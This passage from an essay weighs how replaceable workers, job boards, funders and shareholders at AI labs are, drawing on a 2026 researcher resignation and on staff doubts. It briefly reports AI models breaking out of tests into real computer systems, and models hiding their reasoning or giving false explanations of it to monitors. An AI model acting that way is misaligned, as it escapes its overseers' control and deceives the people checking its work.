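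Coxon's resignation may have slowed Anthropic very little, because the company could probably find another pretraining researcher. But Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. A typical researcher hired instead of him would have done similar work for Anthropic but probably would not have issued a warning that reached so many people.

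Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that two senior researchers still at Anthropic had publicly backed some of what Coxon said. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years above 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, said that the most senior staff were the most concerned. Others had resigned with similar warnings but received less support from people who stayed. Hubinger and Marks made it much harder to dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled former employee, so part of the effect of his resignation came from people who had stayed.

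It isn't clear how much the resignation changed. *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention over the following days, but adds that chief executives fuelled it by calling for a slowdown. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development, but he had already been calling for regulation. The staff statement in July and the summer's incidents, in which AI models broke out of tests and into real computer systems, had also made such a reaction more likely.

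Someone might take a capabilities job to resign as Coxon did. Rogero thinks such plans usually fail because labs show their most important secrets only to senior staff, an employee can blow the whistle only once, and there may never be an obvious moment to do it. Coxon's case is a partial counterexample, since his warning relied on his colleagues' beliefs rather than a secret document. But by then he had spent three years helping to train AI models, and nobody who starts now can count on 100 million readers. Someone who followed this plan would be making a fairly predictable contribution to capabilities in exchange for a small chance of a very large effect.

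Being able to leave also affects how people behave while they stay. 80,000 Hours advises lab employees to keep enough savings and enough friends outside the company that they could quit. Companies often pay partly in shares that employees receive only if they stay long enough. Coxon left two months before he would have received any of his shares, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). He could then say he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's value.

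Carlsmith decided to accept shares for now, though he admitted that they could bias him. He wanted money for his family, his future projects and donations. One critic argued that people who evaluate a lab's safety should make sure they won't lose a fortune if they conclude that the lab should stop. An Anthropic employee replied that his shares hardly affect his decisions, and that friends, status and a secure job bias him far more. That may be true, though people are bad at noticing their own biases. Another commenter thought shares could make an employee's warning more persuasive inside the company, because colleagues would know that the employee stood to lose money too, even if outsiders would have more trust in someone without shares.

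Labs don't always replace safety researchers who leave. In spring 2024 several senior members of OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much more capable than people, resigned over a lack of support. OpenAI had publicly promised the work 20% of its computing power but reportedly had not given the team access to it. The company then dissolved the team. Anyone who assumed that OpenAI would hire other safety researchers would have badly underestimated the loss from these departures, although some of the work may have continued elsewhere in the company.

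A few months earlier, OpenAI's staff had shown how much power they had as a group. The board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in autumn 2023, accusing him of dishonesty, and employees secured his return by threatening to leave. Altman then replaced the board. OpenAI could have replaced almost any one of those employees, but not most of them at once. A similar threat could in principle make a company slow down.

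### Job boards, donors and investors

In February 2024 an 80,000 Hours staff member defended listing jobs at AI labs on its job board, including some unrelated to safety. Ellen had complained that the board described these jobs as "handpicked" to help with the world's most pressing problems, and that many readers would apply without seeing the longer article about the risks. 80,000 Hours had removed one of the engineering jobs Ellen objected to, but kept others.

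In July 2024, Raemon argued in *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* that OpenAI had been too reckless and manipulative to deserve free help with recruitment. The board's manager replied that a listing doesn't endorse an employer, and that the board was by then listing only information security and direct safety jobs at OpenAI. Readers may still take a listing as an endorsement. One of Ellen's commenters asked whether a lab looks more ethical when an organisation known for doing good recommends working there.

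The information on a job board is easier to replace than a worker, because anyone can find a lab's vacancies on the lab's own website. If 60 readers a year get jobs at labs and 50 of them would have applied anyway, the board has added 10 people to the supply. At the earlier illustrative figure of one third of a job per entrant, those 10 people add about three jobs. This is small for an organisation but more than an ordinary applicant adds. The board's recommendation is harder to replace, because few other careers organisations have as much influence over people who worry about AI.

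80,000 Hours has since moved further towards AI: in July 2026 it stopped listing mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change, because it believed AI had become an "all-hands-on-deck" situation. 80,000 Hours' *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) reports that about 88% of users already clicked only or mostly on jobs relevant to transformative AI. Many of these users would probably have found the large labs without help, so the board may make more difference when it leads them to a small safety organisation they had never heard of.

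A funder can be easier to replace than a worker and still cause more acceleration. Money is more replaceable in one sense, because a lab can use any investor's dollars equally well, but a funder can provide a lot of it at once. The expert who used the NeurIPS figure to defend taking capabilities jobs said the argument didn't apply to labs or large funders. A funder who pays for 60 researchers adds 1% to a field of 6,000. Even if other investors would have supplied 95% of that money, the funder still adds one part in 2,000, which is three times what a single researcher adds before any discount for replaceability.

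Buying Anthropic shares on a stock exchange does little to help the company, because the money goes to the previous owner. The purchase only makes it slightly cheaper for Anthropic to raise money or pay staff in shares later. Before Anthropic went public, Nolan reported that its valuation could approach $2 trillion, and a $10,000 investment is one part in 200 million of that. A small shareholder is therefore much easier to replace than a researcher. It is harder to judge how replaceable an early backer was, even if other investors were waiting, because support from someone known for worrying about AI safety may also have reassured recruits and later investors.

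Employees can also be donors. An Anthropic employee has said that the company adds three dollars to every dollar that relatively early staff donate from their shares, on up to half of their holding. Somebody with $10 million in shares who gave away half would therefore direct $20 million to charity. A replacement might give nothing, so this is close to MacAskill's original argument for taking a well-paid job. If the money pays for safety research outside the labs, it could reduce the risk more than the employee's own work does.

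It can also make outside organisations less independent. A charity that expects large gifts of Anthropic shares has a reason to want Anthropic to succeed. In its advice on lab jobs, 80,000 Hours discloses that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded its largest funder, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who owns shares in Anthropic and OpenAI. This doesn't show that the advice is biased, and the advice is quite critical of working at labs. But a donor who funds safety work with a lab's shares has to count this influence as a drawback, and giving the money quickly reduces the influence on the donor but not on the recipients.

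### Doubts among staff

By November 2026 the doubts had spread well beyond those who resigned. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who knew about the companies' internal debates and said that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful models. Some of those models had hidden their reasoning, or given false explanations of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could fix the problems, while others wanted to stop training new models.

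The sources were anonymous, and nobody has published a count of how many employees hold each view. OpenAI told Mills it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and pointed to its recent delay in training. Neither reply shows what the companies would do if a rival released a similar model first. Several employees told Mills they feared that executives would put profit before safety.

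If these doubts are as common as Mills reports, an employee who refuses to train the next model can be less sure that a colleague will take over. When the same evidence worries everyone who could do the job, one person's refusal suggests that others may refuse too, whereas the usual calculation assumes that the replacement doesn't share the refuser's objections. Stopping a project would still take far more people, and a lab could replace those who refuse with new recruits or AI agents.

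Staff can use that influence in ways other than refusing. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* tells staff at frontier companies that they have "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon". It cites OpenAI employees who challenged the company's political activities and won clarifications and commitments. It also names former employees, such as Jade Leung, who became chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the AI Futures Project. These are some of the most successful cases, so they're a poor guide to what an ordinary engineer can expect. But they show that people can still use what they learned at a lab after someone else has taken their old job.

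Staff at both companies have also debated keeping future frontier models for internal use. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that this would not make a model safe, since the company would still train and use it. Keeping models internal would also change which safety researchers are hard to replace. A university or government institute can study a publicly available model, but if a lab keeps its most dangerous model to itself, outsiders can test it only with the lab's permission. A safety researcher who resigned from that lab could still warn people about the model, but might be unable to keep studying it.
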